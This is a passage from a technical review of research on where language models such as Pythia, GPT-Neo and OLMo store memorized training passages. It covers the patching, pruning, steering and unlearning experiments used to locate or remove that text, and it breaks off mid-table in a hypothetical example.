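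The comparison between checkpoints measures how readily a model learns a passage, not how long it retains it. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they inserted the passages only during the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the passages were spread throughout training. The model may have learned the late passages more readily because it was better by then, or it may have had less time to forget them. Huang and colleagues reduced the effect of forgetting by measuring recall after the same number of exposures from each checkpoint.

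*Apertus* (2025), a report on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, found signs of the opposite effect. The models seemed to retain book passages from the first nine trillion tokens of training better than those from the next three trillion. The report calls this only a potential effect, and the models barely memorized the passages.

### Which recalled tokens depend on the prefix

If a prefix puts the model into a state that contains the whole continuation, every recalled token should depend on that state. Huang and colleagues next tested this prediction with activation patching.

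The researchers gave the treatment model a memorized prefix and let it recite until it was about to produce token t of the continuation. They then replaced the state at one prefix position and one layer with a state from a random text in the Pile, and repeated this for every position and layer.

For each location l, let p_l be the share of trials in which the model still produces the memorized token. The dependence of token t on the prefix is then

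d_t = 1 − min p_l

where the minimum is over all locations. For example, suppose that replacing the state at "Dursley" in layer 9 leaves the memorized token in place in only 20% of trials, and that no other replacement does more damage. Then d_t is 0.8. The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but this must be a slip. The paper states that the first recalled token always scores 1, because the model computes it directly from the last layer's state at the end of the prefix. With a maximum, one irrelevant location would be enough to bring that score down to zero.

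The main test used 50 injected passages, some of them shuffled, in 160M-parameter models trained from step 80,000. The paper gives the injection rate as one in 10 million examples. One in 10,000 seems more likely, since the data reserved for these runs contained only about two million examples.

The later a recalled token came in the continuation, the less likely it was to depend on the prefix. In the Harry Potter sentence, "thank" depends on the name "Dursley", while "much" depends only on "thank" and "very". Other tokens depended on ones they were grammatically linked to, such as an object on the verb before it or a closing bracket on the opening one. In passages with no clear structure, recalled tokens depended on more of the prefix, particularly its rarer words. The researchers found the same overall pattern in the fully trained 6.9B model, using 50 passages it had memorized from the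 Pile, so the pattern is not limited to injected text or to the smallest model.

Recall depended mostly on states in the middle layers, where the model has already combined each token with its context. This suggests that recall responds to something more abstract than an exact string of words, and the 6.9B model's behaviour supports that. It still recited the Harry Potter sentence when the researchers moved the Dursleys to Oak Street or changed their house number to ten. It also recited the sentence after "The Dursley family … were pleased to declare", but not after "Mr and Mrs Dursley … were glad to say". Substitutions with a related meaning were more likely to preserve recall than random ones, but didn't always. The researchers used altered prompts like these to test unlearning methods.

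Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may simply predict the tokens that don't depend on the prefix. This is convincing for a word like "much". But the model could have memorized other tokens that show no dependence on the prefix.

One reason is that the researchers replaced the state at only one location at a time, which can miss duplicated information, just as ablation can. If "Dursley" and "Privet Drive" both identify the same book, damaging either one alone may have no effect, even though damaging both would make the model fail.

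The recited text also becomes part of the prompt. When the model predicts the thirtieth token of the continuation, it already has the previous 29 to work from, and these may identify the passage better than the original prefix does. The model could then retrieve memorized content without using the prefix at all. This would fit Lasy and colleagues' finding that a circuit that keeps recitation going may be unable to start it.

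More fundamentally, the test locates information in the text, whereas the two views differ about the weights. A dedicated attention head could read the prefix at the start of a recitation and the recited words later on, so the information would be spread over many tokens even though recall depended on one component.

Activation patching, like ablation, can put a model into states it doesn't normally produce, as *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) notes. Here, such states would probably disrupt the model's predictions and make tokens appear to depend on the prefix when they don't. The lack of measured dependence for some tokens is therefore less likely to be an artefact.

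The control model gives a more direct estimate of how much the treatment model could fill in without memorizing. In the 160M models, the control correctly predicted about 25% of the memorized tokens, though it had never trained on the passages. To predict the other 75%, the treatment model needed something it had learned from the injected passages. The sample included shuffled text, so the control's share may be higher for ordinary prose.

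### Swapping states between the two models

The shared-machinery view can still be right about those remaining tokens, because the treatment model may process what it learned about them with machinery it already had. To test this, Huang and colleagues copied internal states from the treatment model into the control model to see to what extent the control model's weights could turn those states into memorized tokens.

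Both models read the same memorized prefix. At a chosen layer, the researchers copy states from the treatment model into the control at every position in the prefix, then check whether the control produces the memorized token. They do this in three ways, which together isolate the contribution of a single component, such as the layer's MLP.

In the first version, they copy the residual stream from the layer below and the output of the layer's attention heads. The control's MLP still works from the control's own input, so it receives nothing from the treatment model. The success rate is p_none. In the second version, they also copy the input to the MLP, which the control then processes with its own weights. This gives p_in. In the third, they copy the MLP's output, so the control receives everything that the treatment model had computed by the end of that layer. This gives p_out. The reuse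 ratio is

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Suppose the control produces the memorized token in 10% of cases in the first version, 40% in the second and 60% in the third. The treatment model's MLP adds 50 percentage points, and the control's MLP adds 30 when given the same input, so R = 30/50 = 0.6. An R of 1 would mean that the control's MLP adds as much as the treatment model's, while an R of 0 would mean that the contribution comes entirely from what the treatment model's MLP weights had learned. The researchers calculated the same ratio for attention.

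The researchers applied the method to the 160M models, using about 2,000 memorized tokens from 120 passages and leaving out the quarter that the control could already predict. The states were largely compatible. When the researchers copied the treatment model's last-layer states into the control, it produced the memorized token in 85% of cases.

In most layers, R was above 50% for both attention and MLPs. It was only about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, counting from zero. Huang and colleagues concluded that the treatment model recalls passages largely through computations learned from general language modelling. They added that the components with low R probably store memorized information.

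The swaps could make the control produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but not recite a passage. By four tokens, the success rate was effectively zero. The published values of R therefore describe the production of a single token.

The researchers take the short runs as further evidence that memorized information is spread across tokens. The runs also show that general machinery cannot sustain a recitation started by copied states. Those states cover only the prefix, so the control has to process each token it generates with its own lower layers, and it soon departs from the passage. The treatment model's weights must therefore keep contributing something specific to the passage throughout the recitation. Defenders of either view can accept this, but it means ordinary prediction contributes less than the example of "thank you very much" might suggest.

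### How much of the sharing comes from the design

Some of the reuse follows from how Huang and colleagues made the two models. Both started from the same checkpoint, and the data for their further training contained about two million examples of 256 tokens, equal to about 0.3% of the text Pythia had trained on by step 80,000. If a component's weights are the same in both models, p_in equals p_out and R is exactly 1, whatever part the component plays in recall. So a component whose weights have barely changed will usually have a high R.

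Reuse has also appeared in other models with a common origin. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) used swaps between models to study entity tracking, or keeping track of the properties of things mentioned in a text. Three fine-tuned versions still had the circuit that the original model used for this task, and it worked in the same way. The study covered only one task, so it can't show how general the result is, but it suggests that reuse isn't specific to memorization.

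Huang and colleagues' design did not force the model to reuse what it had already learned. Training could have changed every layer substantially to store the passages, and the high ratios show that this was not necessary. Much of a model's real training data also comes after it has developed general abilities, so the experiment resembles the later stages of pretraining. It is weaker evidence about passages repeated from the start of pretraining, when general abilities and memorized text develop together.

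A high R in an upper layer also doesn't show where the memorized information came from. *Weight Patching* warns that a component can seem important when it only collects or amplifies signals from earlier ones. In the swaps, an upper layer of the control receives states that the treatment model's lower layers have altered. If those lower layers have written enough into the residual stream to identify the passage, or even the next word, an ordinary upper layer could pass this on and score a high R without storing any of the passage. The high ratios would then be consistent with storage in a few low layers and general machinery above them.

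On this reading, the results partly agree with the dedicated-components view. Stoehr and colleagues' gradient scores also pointed to the lower layers of GPT-Neo, including the head in layer 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but argue that an R of about 30% still makes the memorized information hard to isolate, because the control's weights supply nearly a third of the effect even for a single token.

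The swaps can't show how concentrated the storage is within those layers, because each one treats all of a layer's attention, or its whole MLP, as a single unit. The changes that matter for a passage could be in a few neurons or spread over thousands. The training experiments narrow the location only a little further. A model in which only the attention weights could change did not memorize the passages, and the researchers concluded that MLPs are strictly necessary. But MLPs hold about twice as many of Pythia's weights as attention heads (35% against 17%), so they also had more room to store text.

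The ratio R is unreliable when a component has little effect. Huang and colleagues say that it is meaningful only when the difference between p_out and p_none is large. If p_none, p_in and p_out were 58%, 59% and 60%, R would be 0.5, but that difference would be only two percentage points. Huang and colleagues also computed R only for the 160M models, and larger models memorize more and may divide recall differently among their components.

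Moving weights instead of states would test storage more directly. *Weight Patching* does this for instruction following by copying the weights of individual components from a specialized model into the model it was derived from. In Pythia, this would mean copying the treatment model's low-layer MLP weights into the control model and prompting it with a memorized prefix. If the control then recited the passage, those layers would contain what it had lacked. If it recited the passage only after receiving weights from most of the network, the case for distributed storage would be much stronger.

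Repeating the swaps on models with less shared history would also help. Wei and colleagues have released pairs of fully pretrained 1B and 8B models, with and without the same inserted passages. High reuse ratios there would be harder to attribute to a common checkpoint. Low ratios would be more ambiguous, because the two models might store the passages differently or have internal states that are no longer interchangeable.

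## Removing the located weights and testing what survives

If recall of a passage depends on a small set of weights, deleting those weights should delete the passage and little else. Early results from image classifiers suggested this was feasible. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on data in which 10% of the images had wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorizing them. For each image tested, they then zeroed the most important neurons or channels (a channel applies one filter across the whole image) one at a time until the prediction changed. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, this took an average of 5.1 neurons or channels for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The critical neurons were spread across many layers, and removing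 those for a mislabelled image did less harm to other predictions than removing those for a correctly labelled one.

Unlike a memorized passage, a wrong label is a single output that contradicts what the network has learned from other images. While the network was learning the wrong labels, their gradients pointed nearly opposite to those of the correct labels. After a few neurons are removed, the network uses its general knowledge to predict the right class. A passage is a chain of dozens of predictions, many of which general knowledge supports. Huang and colleagues also point out that the text language models memorize is neither rare nor noisy.

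One technique that removed memorized labels from an image classifier failed on a language model. Maini and colleagues reserved some neurons for individual examples during training and deleted them afterwards, which cut accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1%. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues tried this on a small language model in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (2024). The model memorized nothing but also failed to learn ordinary text.

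### Planting a sentence and looking for it

Localization is hard to check in a language model because nobody knows in advance where the model stores a passage. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked MLP neurons at random and fine-tuned only the vectors those neurons write to the residual stream. They stopped when the loss fell below 0.05, which means a typical probability of at least 95% for each token.

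The researchers then checked how many of these neurons each of five localization methods could find. Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and records how much the loss rises. Activations ranks neurons by how much each adds to the layer's output. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as a neuron's activation goes from zero to its actual value. Slimming and Hard Concrete, from research on shrinking networks, learn a mask over all the neurons at once that switches off as many as possible while preserving the sentence.

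The table shows the share of planted neurons that each method found when the sentence was in 1% of the neurons and the method could pick 1% of each layer:

| Method | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 XL 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5% | 29.7% | 34.3% | 36.8% |
| Slimming | 48.1% | 19.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |
| Zero-Out | 24.9% | 4.1% | 10.6% | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% | 4.3% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
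| Activations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The two pruning methods did far better than chance but missed at least half of the planted neurons. Zero-Out did badly in GPT-2 XL, where the sentence was spread over about 3,000 neurons and removing any one of them made little difference.

The planting also shows how compact storage can be. In another version of the test, the researchers used only 0.1% of the neurons, about 37 in the smallest model. They chose these neurons at random, the model already used them for other text, and every other weight involved in producing the sentence came from ordinary training. A passage can therefore have a small, definite location that isn't dedicated to it.

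### Deleting passages from ordinary training

Chang and colleagues' other benchmark uses passages that models had memorized during pretraining: 505 for each of the two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. Each passage has a 32-token prefix and a 48-token continuation. For each one, the researchers zeroed the neurons that a localization method ranked highest, then measured the effect on that passage, on the other memorized passages, and on perplexity for 2,048 sequences from the Pile. They allowed only zeroing because fine-tuning can remove an output even when the method has picked the wrong neurons.

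Zeroing the 0.5% of neurons (roughly 2,500) that Hard Concrete picked in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the passage's tokens on average. The comparable number for a mislabelled image is about five neurons. The model may have got some of the remaining tokens right through ordinary prediction, since the test supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step.

The neurons were not specific to one passage either, since all five methods struggled to erase the target without damaging recall of the others. Memorized passages may share a mechanism of their own, which would be consistent with the dedicated-components view. However, Huang and colleagues note that pruning these neurons also raises perplexity on other text, so at least some of them seem to serve general prediction.

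### What altered prompts recover

The deletion benchmark prompts the model with the original prefix, so it doesn't test whether other prompts still lead to the passage. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 125M with three removal methods: gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the passage; Stoehr and colleagues' fine-tuning of a sparse set of weights; and the neuron pruning that Chang and colleagues studied.

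For each passage, they generated about 1,000 variants of its 50-token prefix. Some variants started later in the passage or ran up to 20 tokens further into it. Others replaced a word with a similar one. The researchers recorded the longest exact match that any variant produced, and averaged it over passages:

| Removal method | Original prefix | Shifted prefixes | Reworded prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
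| Gradient ascent | 19 tokens | 35 tokens | 31 tokens |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 tokens | 36 tokens | 34 tokens |
| Neuron pruning | 4 tokens | 14 tokens | 11 tokens |

Altered prompts recovered about 10 to 15 more tokens on average. For the two fine-tuning methods, the share of passages the model could still reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%. Taking the best of 1,000 prompts makes a chance match more likely, and the prompts that ran further into the passage contained some of the text being tested. But the reworded prefixes contained none of that text and still recovered more than 30 tokens after either kind of fine-tuning, which is unlikely to be chance.

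Neuron pruning did better in the stress tests, but partly because it damaged the model. The pruned model often produced repetitive text when given altered prefixes, and a model that does this will fail a recall test whether or not its weights still encode the passage. The tests covered only the passages that each method had targeted, so they don't show whether the edits also affected recall of other memorized text.

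The shared-machinery view predicts that the text can be recovered, because many prompts can put a model into a similar state. But the same result could occur if the passage had its own weights and the removal methods missed some of them.

### Sparing the weights that other text needs

Pruning may do so much damage because the search measures only how much a part matters to the memorized passage. Sakarvadia and colleagues' BalancedSubnet also accounts for other text. It learns a score for each weight and selects the weights whose scores pass a cutoff. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so training ignores the cutoff when it updates the scores. The objective favours selecting weights that matter for memorized passages and penalizes selecting weights that matter for other text. The researchers then set the selected weights to zero.

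They tested this on Pythia models using the passages that Chang and colleagues had collected. In the 6.9B model, BalancedSubnet reduced the share of passages recited in full from 89.31% to 6.53% and raised perplexity from 19.46 to 22.73. Without the penalty, the share fell to 3.17%, but perplexity rose to 29.41. In the 2.8B model, BalancedSubnet reduced the share from 53.47% to 9.11% and raised perplexity from 21.98 to 23.02.

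The effect of the penalty suggests that many of the weights that matter most for recall also matter for other text, but a search can avoid most of these shared weights and still break recall. This is better evidence for the dedicated-components view than the neuron pruning results are. Still, the edit weakened the 6.9B model considerably, leaving it slightly worse at predicting text than the unedited 2.8B model.

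The main experiments don't report results for held-out passages or altered prompts, so the selected weights may matter only for those particular recitations.

The result may also be hard to reproduce. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) reports that BalancedSubnet left 86.73% of the passages memorized in Pythia 6.9B, with a lower perplexity than before the edit. For the 2.8B model, it reports 5.94% memorized but a perplexity of 31.52. Different settings might explain the gap. The paper's running time for the 6.9B model matches the original paper's to a hundredth of a second, so its table may also mix new results with copied ones.

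### Blocking recall without finding the text

Zhang and colleagues' own method intervenes while the model generates text, without changing the weights. At one layer, it measures how far the residual stream points in a "probe" direction. If the value passes a threshold, the method subtracts a correction along a second direction.

To calibrate these directions, the researchers compared the probability the model gave each token with the probability from a reference model that had seen less of the text. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of token positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the model's total advantage. Much of what a model gains from exposure to a passage is therefore concentrated in a minority of its tokens. This fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary prediction fills in the rest, although the result is about positions in the text, not locations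 in the network.

In Pythia 6.9B, the method reduced recitation from 89.31% to 6.96%, but perplexity rose by half, from 19.46 to 29.15. The recitation figures are for exact recall from the original prefix. The researchers also ran adversarial extraction tests, but the main results don't include a separate figure for passages left out of the calibration.

Steering can suppress recall even when the direction used has nothing to do with memorization. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 well-known books and added a randomly chosen direction to its internal activations as it answered. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable features. In 100 runs with different features, layers and strengths, strong steering sharply reduced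 the overlap with the real openings, and no particular feature stood out.

The model's writing also got worse. In a separate paraphrasing task, the perplexity of its output, as measured by GPT-2, averaged 1.9 times the normal level. Steering in later layers did less harm than in earlier ones. The researchers used the same wording for every request, so they did not test altered prompts. They also had no need for held-out passages, because they hadn't fitted the directions to any passages. The experiment is most useful as a control, because if steering in a random direction can stop a recitation, stopping it with a chosen intervention is weak evidence of where the text is stored.

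Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, make a much narrower change. Zeroing a neuron removes everything it contributes, including its contributions to other text. They instead edit the vector that the neuron writes, so as to lower the score of one memorized token. Let W be the matrix whose columns convert the residual stream into token scores, u the column for the target token, e a vector with a 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and δ the requested change in the token's score. The change to the neuron's vector is the z that minimizes

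‖Wᵀz − δe‖²

which gives z = δ(WWᵀ)⁻¹u. This comes as close as possible to changing the target's score by δ while leaving all other scores alone. It can't do so exactly, because a model has many more tokens than dimensions in its residual stream.

The researchers tested the method on 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduced closely when given their original prefixes. For each 20-token continuation, the method made at most five changes to neurons' output vectors, at the positions where an edit seemed likely to work best. Greedy decoding still recovered 14.51% of the continuations afterwards. Adding sampling and beam search, which explores several continuations at once, raised the figure to 24.45%. With up to 20 changes per passage, it fell to 2.05%.

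Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed when the researchers edited the model for one passage at a time. But in other contexts that called for the same tokens, five changes damaged 19.31% of predictions, and 20 changes damaged 53.34%. The harm also accumulated as the researchers edited more passages. After 50 passages, with up to five changes each, perplexity had risen by 1.30 from 16.59. After 100, it had risen by an average of 52.88, though the increase ranged from 1.51 to 107.65 depending on the order of the edits.

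At least 84% of the changes were in the last eight layers, whereas the GPT-Neo and Pythia experiments suggested that memorized text is stored in lower layers. The method may therefore prevent the model from outputting the text while leaving the stored copy in place. Hakimi and colleagues claim only to suppress a continuation, not to remove the underlying information. They varied the decoding but not the prefix. They also fitted each edit to a single passage, so the experiment doesn't test whether different passages share a mechanism.

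### Deleting data from known weights

When a removal method fails, it is unclear whether the text had no location of its own or the method looked in the wrong place. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by choosing which weights would store the data. They continued training OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. They then tried to remove the data about three groups while keeping the data about the other three.

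To test whether unlearning methods edited the right weights, the researchers calculated the probability that a random weight from the target groups showed stronger signs of editing than a random weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the 1B model, SimNPO, which fine-tunes a model against the unwanted answers, scored 0.515, the best of three existing methods. An "oracle" method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle.

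A method can therefore stop an output while mostly editing the wrong weights, so successful unlearning is poor evidence of where a model stored something. A method's failure to find the data also doesn't show that the data had no location. Chang and colleagues' pruning methods did much better at finding planted text, but their task was easier because they looked for whole neurons in a model that had learned one new sentence. The LACUNA targets were individual weights scattered through a model that had also kept learning from ordinary text.

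Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the deleted data could come back. They fine-tuned the edited models on data about other invented people, then tried 200 times to extract each of 100 deleted email addresses. The oracle's model leaked the fewest addresses. But for numerical data such as phone numbers, SimNPO's model resisted extraction as well as the oracle's, so editing the right weights was not always necessary for lasting removal. They also tested the methods on paraphrased questions, but the fine-tuning test is more demanding because it changes the model as well as the prompt.

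The oracle removed the addresses with little loss of general ability, so clean deletion is possible when data sit in known weights. But the researchers had forced the data into those weights, and the models recalled short personal details in answer to questions rather than long passages of prose. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not store memories so locally. For sensitive data, they suggest confining memorization to chosen weights during training instead of locating it afterwards.

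## Passages the model guesses and passages it recalls

Most of the experiments so far chose passages solely because the model reproduces them. Both a newspaper paragraph and a list of the numbers from 181 to 202 can qualify, but a model that can count can produce the list without having memorized it. If the two kinds of passage depend on different parts of the network, there may be no single answer to where memorization is located.

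### Recited, reconstructed and recollected passages

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng et al., 2024) divides memorized passages into three kinds, using a public list of all the 32-extractable sequences that Pythia models reproduce from the Pile. A passage counts as recited if the Pile contains more than five copies of it. If there are five or fewer copies and the text follows a template, it counts as reconstructed. All other passages count as recollected. The template rule recognizes only short repeating sequences and numbers that increase in equal steps.

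| Kind | Example | Copies in the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | A blog's description of itself as "a regular guy's view of life, food, cocktails, fitness, and fun" | 52 |
| Reconstructed | The numbers from 181 to 202 | 2 |
| Recollected | The Bible passage that begins "Strive to enter through the narrow door" | 4 |

The researchers chose the threshold of five copies by comparing the model's perplexity on memorized and non-memorized sequences. The difference was greatest for sequences with six copies and almost disappeared for those with very many. Thresholds of one and ten copies did no better at predicting which sequences the model would memorize.

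Any such threshold can separate passages that are otherwise alike. One passage classed as recited is a list from the Book of Revelation that repeats "from the tribe of" and "12,000" and changes only the name of the tribe. It has seven copies. If it had five, the same text would be classed as recollected.

Pythia 12B memorized about 1.57 million recited sequences, 250,000 recollected ones and 55,000 reconstructed ones, or 83.7%, 13.3% and 2.9% of the total. Compared with the 70-million-parameter model, it memorized 4.3 times as many recited sequences and 13.5 times as many recollected ones, but only 1.8 times as many reconstructed ones. Even a very small model can complete simple templates, which suggests that this is a general skill. (The paper prints 4.1% for the reconstructed share in the 12B model, which doesn't match its own counts. It also reports a sudden rise in reconstruction late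 in training, but this disappears when the percentage is corrected.)

These categories describe the text and how often it occurs. Prashanth and colleagues showed that the categories help predict what a model will memorize, but did not test whether the model produces the three kinds of passage differently.

### Sorting passages by their attention patterns

*Guess or Recall?*, by Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, tests this using attention weights. For a passage of 64 tokens, each attention head produces a 64 × 64 grid showing how much each position attends to itself and to each earlier position. Some patterns are visible in the grid, such as a diagonal line when the continuation repeats part of the prefix. The line appears because each repeated token attends to the matching part of the earlier text.

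The researchers treated these grids as images. They merged the heads in each layer into one grid by taking the largest or the average value at each position. They then trained convolutional neural networks, which recognize local patterns wherever they occur in an image, to identify each passage's class. They used 4,000 passages per class for training and 2,000 for testing, and repeated the process for Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters.

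If a taxonomy groups passages that the model processes alike, the classifier should learn it easily. The researchers compared 54 taxonomies, which split the memorized passages by number of copies, by how predictable the continuation was from the prefix, or by whether the text was code. They measured performance by the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most members of a class and rarely assigns other passages to it. Each taxonomy's result is the score of its worst class:

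| Classes | Lowest F1 score |
|---|---|
| Non-memorized, guessed, recalled | 89.0% |
| Non-memorized, template, other memorized | 87.7% |
| Non-memorized, at most 50 copies, code, other memorized | 72.8% |
| Non-memorized, recited, reconstructed, recollected | 64.7% |

Three classes are easier to tell apart than four, but the gap between the taxonomies remains after adjusting for the number of classes. On a scale where chance is 0% and perfect classification is 100%, the best three-class taxonomy scores 83.6%, the best four-class taxonomy scores 63.7%, and Prashanth and colleagues' taxonomy scores about 53%.

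In the best taxonomy, a passage is guessed if it follows a template or if its continuation overlaps substantially with its prefix. One measure of overlap is ROUGE-L:

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

Here m and n are the numbers of words in the prefix and continuation, and LCS is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The other measure, ROUGE-3, counts shared runs of three words. A score of at least 0.5 on either measure is enough for a memorized passage to count as guessed. All other memorized passages count as recalled, however many copies there are. For example, a list of software libraries with five copies, in which each line repeats most of the previous one, was classed as recollected under the old rules but is classed as guessed under the new ones.

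The paper says only that "a significant proportion" of extractable passages are guessed. For Pythia 12B, the share is at least 2.9%, because reconstructed passages make up that much and all count as guessed. The share probably varies with the kind of text and is lower for longer continuations, as in the Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues.

The classifier results don't show where to draw the line between guessed and recalled passages. When the researchers varied both overlap thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, the lowest F1 score stayed between 87.9% and 89.2%. A higher threshold would put fewer passages in the guessed class while fitting the attention patterns about equally well. The overlap rule adds only 1.3 percentage points to the template rule.

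A larger problem is that the rule selects passages with repeated text, and repetition is easy to see in an attention grid. The classifier may therefore be detecting repetition, whether or not the model needed its memory to produce the passage. The rule should count the list of tribes as guessed because most of its words recur, but the model can't work out from the earlier names that "Zebulun" comes next. The opposite error is also possible, because ordinary knowledge of English is enough to continue "thank you very" with "much" even if the prefix doesn't contain the word. A useful control would check whether non-memorized passages with the same amount of repetition produce the same attention patterns.

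### Passages with few copies

The classifier performed worst on recollected passages. The researchers concluded that memorization after a few exposures has no distinct attention mechanism and may be an illusion. They proposed that these passages belong with the recited or reconstructed ones.

The results support the weaker conclusion that rare and common memorized passages differ in their attention patterns, although the two groups overlap. The classifier correctly identified 67% of recollected passages, when chance would be 25%. It mistook 18% for reconstructed passages, 9% for recited ones and 6% for non-memorized ones. Another of the 54 taxonomies divided memorized passages only by whether they had more than five copies, and its lowest F1 score was 80.4%. The difference could come from the text itself, for example if one group contains more code.

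Similar attention patterns would not prove that the model recalls both kinds of passage in the same way, either. The classifier was given no information about the MLPs, where the Pythia experiments suggest much of the memorized text is stored. Eichin and colleagues also found that recited and recollected passages have different training histories.

The researchers go further and call duplication a necessary condition for verbatim memorization. Their experiment can't establish this, because it compares passages the model has already memorized and doesn't vary how often the model saw them. They cite Huang and colleagues for support, who found that most apparently rare sequences were templates or variants of more common text.

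Prashanth and colleagues considered a related explanation, that a rare sequence of tokens might be a common string tokenized differently. They counted close variants of each passage and found that rare passages with more variants were no more likely to be memorized, and were sometimes less likely to be. They suggest that the model learns the small differences between versions of a legal or religious text. However, the retraining experiments described earlier, in which deleting near-copies removed nearly all the completions, are stronger evidence than this correlation.

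### Early and late layers

The same classifiers offer a possible explanation for why some studies link memorization to early layers and others to late ones. For each passage, the researchers calculated which parts of the attention grids would raise the classifier's score for each class. Call this map B(t) for class t. They then subtracted the average map for the other classes from the map for the correct one:

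C = B(correct class) − average of B(other classes)

They discarded negative values, multiplied the result by the attention weights and averaged it over many passages. The final map shows which attention patterns distinguish one class from the others.

In the 12B model, which the paper describes as having 36 layers, the patterns for guessed passages were strongest in the lower layers and peaked at layer 6. They were mostly diagonal lines leading back to the prefix, as expected when a continuation repeats earlier text. For recalled passages, the most important layers were 31 to 36, where tokens attended to the few tokens just before them. The middle layers mattered most for non-memorized text.

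On this account, Stoehr and colleagues found an early-layer head in GPT-Neo because many of their passages were guessable. *Guess or Recall?* reports that 54% of their samples are code, whose strict syntax makes the next token easier to predict. Studies that reduced memorization by switching off attention in the highest layers would have affected recalled passages instead. *Guess or Recall?* adds that the language skills used in recall differ from the model's general abilities. If so, it might be possible to disrupt recall without much harm to other text.

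The explanation for the early layers is plausible, and it would apply to passages like the newsletter notice from *The Nation*, whose prefix already contained part of the continuation. But code isn't necessarily guessable, and Stoehr and colleagues removed the most repetitive paragraphs before their analysis. The attention head they described also attended to rare tokens in all kinds of paragraphs, rather than showing the diagonal pattern that marks guessed passages in Pythia.

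The claim about the upper layers goes beyond what the method can show. If a pattern in a middle layer is essential for all three classes, it doesn't help the classifier tell them apart, so the subtraction largely removes it and the layer will seem unimportant for recall. In the patching experiments on Pythia, recall depended mostly on states in the middle layers, which this kind of classifier could easily miss.

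Attention weights also don't show whether the information a head reads is necessary for producing the next token. Testing this would require switching off the relevant heads and measuring the effect on guessed and recalled passages separately, which the researchers suggest as future work.

### Starting and continuing a recitation

Lasy and colleagues intervened in the model to test whether it starts a recitation the same way it continues one. They shortened each memorized prefix to the point where the next token decides whether the model recites. They placed that point where the output's BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original in short runs of words, fell below 0.3.

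For the dataset on starting a recitation, the researchers took prompts after which the model is more likely to predict a different token from the one in the memorized text. They paired each with a similar prompt from non-memorized text after which the model does predict the required token. For example, one prompt describes Kim Woon-sung as "a South Korean fencer". The memorized text ends the sentence there, but the model is more likely to continue with "who". The researchers paired this prompt with one about Seong Nak-gun, "a South Korean sprinter", after which the model predicts a full stop. They then copied signals from the second prompt into the first to find the connections that would make the model end the sentence. The pairs for continuing a recitation, described earlier, differed only in their last token.

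The 141-connection circuit for starting a recitation was also important for continuing one, but the circuits for continuing only partly worked for starting. On the starting task, the 14-connection circuit for continuing reproduced 41% of the effect of replacing all the signals, and a larger one with 141 connections reproduced 73%. The researchers concluded that circuits that start recitation can also maintain it, but circuits that only maintain it cannot start it.

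The size of the starting circuit depends on how the researchers measured success. The 141 connections were enough to change the gap between the memorized token's score and the preferred token's, but that gap can also change because the preferred token's score falls. When the researchers looked only at the memorized token's score, the smallest successful circuit had 1,923 connections, about 6% of the total. The 141-connection circuit may therefore work partly by making "who" less likely.

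It is also unclear whether the circuit has much to do with memory. The sentence about the sprinter was not memorized, so its signals can't contain the memorized text about the fencer. They may only indicate that a sentence could end here, and ending it happens to return the model to the memorized text. In that case, the circuit would be part of ordinary prediction.

Results on other kinds of text also suggest that blocking a recitation is easier than causing one. Disrupting the starting circuit stopped most recitation of GitHub code. But when the researchers tried to restore recitation in GitHub prompts that had diverged from the memorized text, the model initially ranked about 10% of the memorized tokens first, and neither circuit raised that share above 13%. The researchers suggest that interventions that block recitation may just promote other tokens.

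Lasy and colleagues did not separate guessed from recalled passages. Their printed examples are short Wikipedia biographies with standard phrases such as "Category:1907 births", so the model could guess much of the text without recalling it.

### How mixing the two kinds affects the dispute

Suppose that a model reproduces 100 test passages, of which it guesses 60 and recalls 40. Part A of the network stores the recalled passages and does little else. Part B copies and extends repeated patterns in any text. A researcher who doesn't know this switches off each part in turn:

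| Part switched off | Guessed passages left | Recalled passages left | Total left | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 | 10.0 |
| A | 60 | 0 | 60 | 10.1 |
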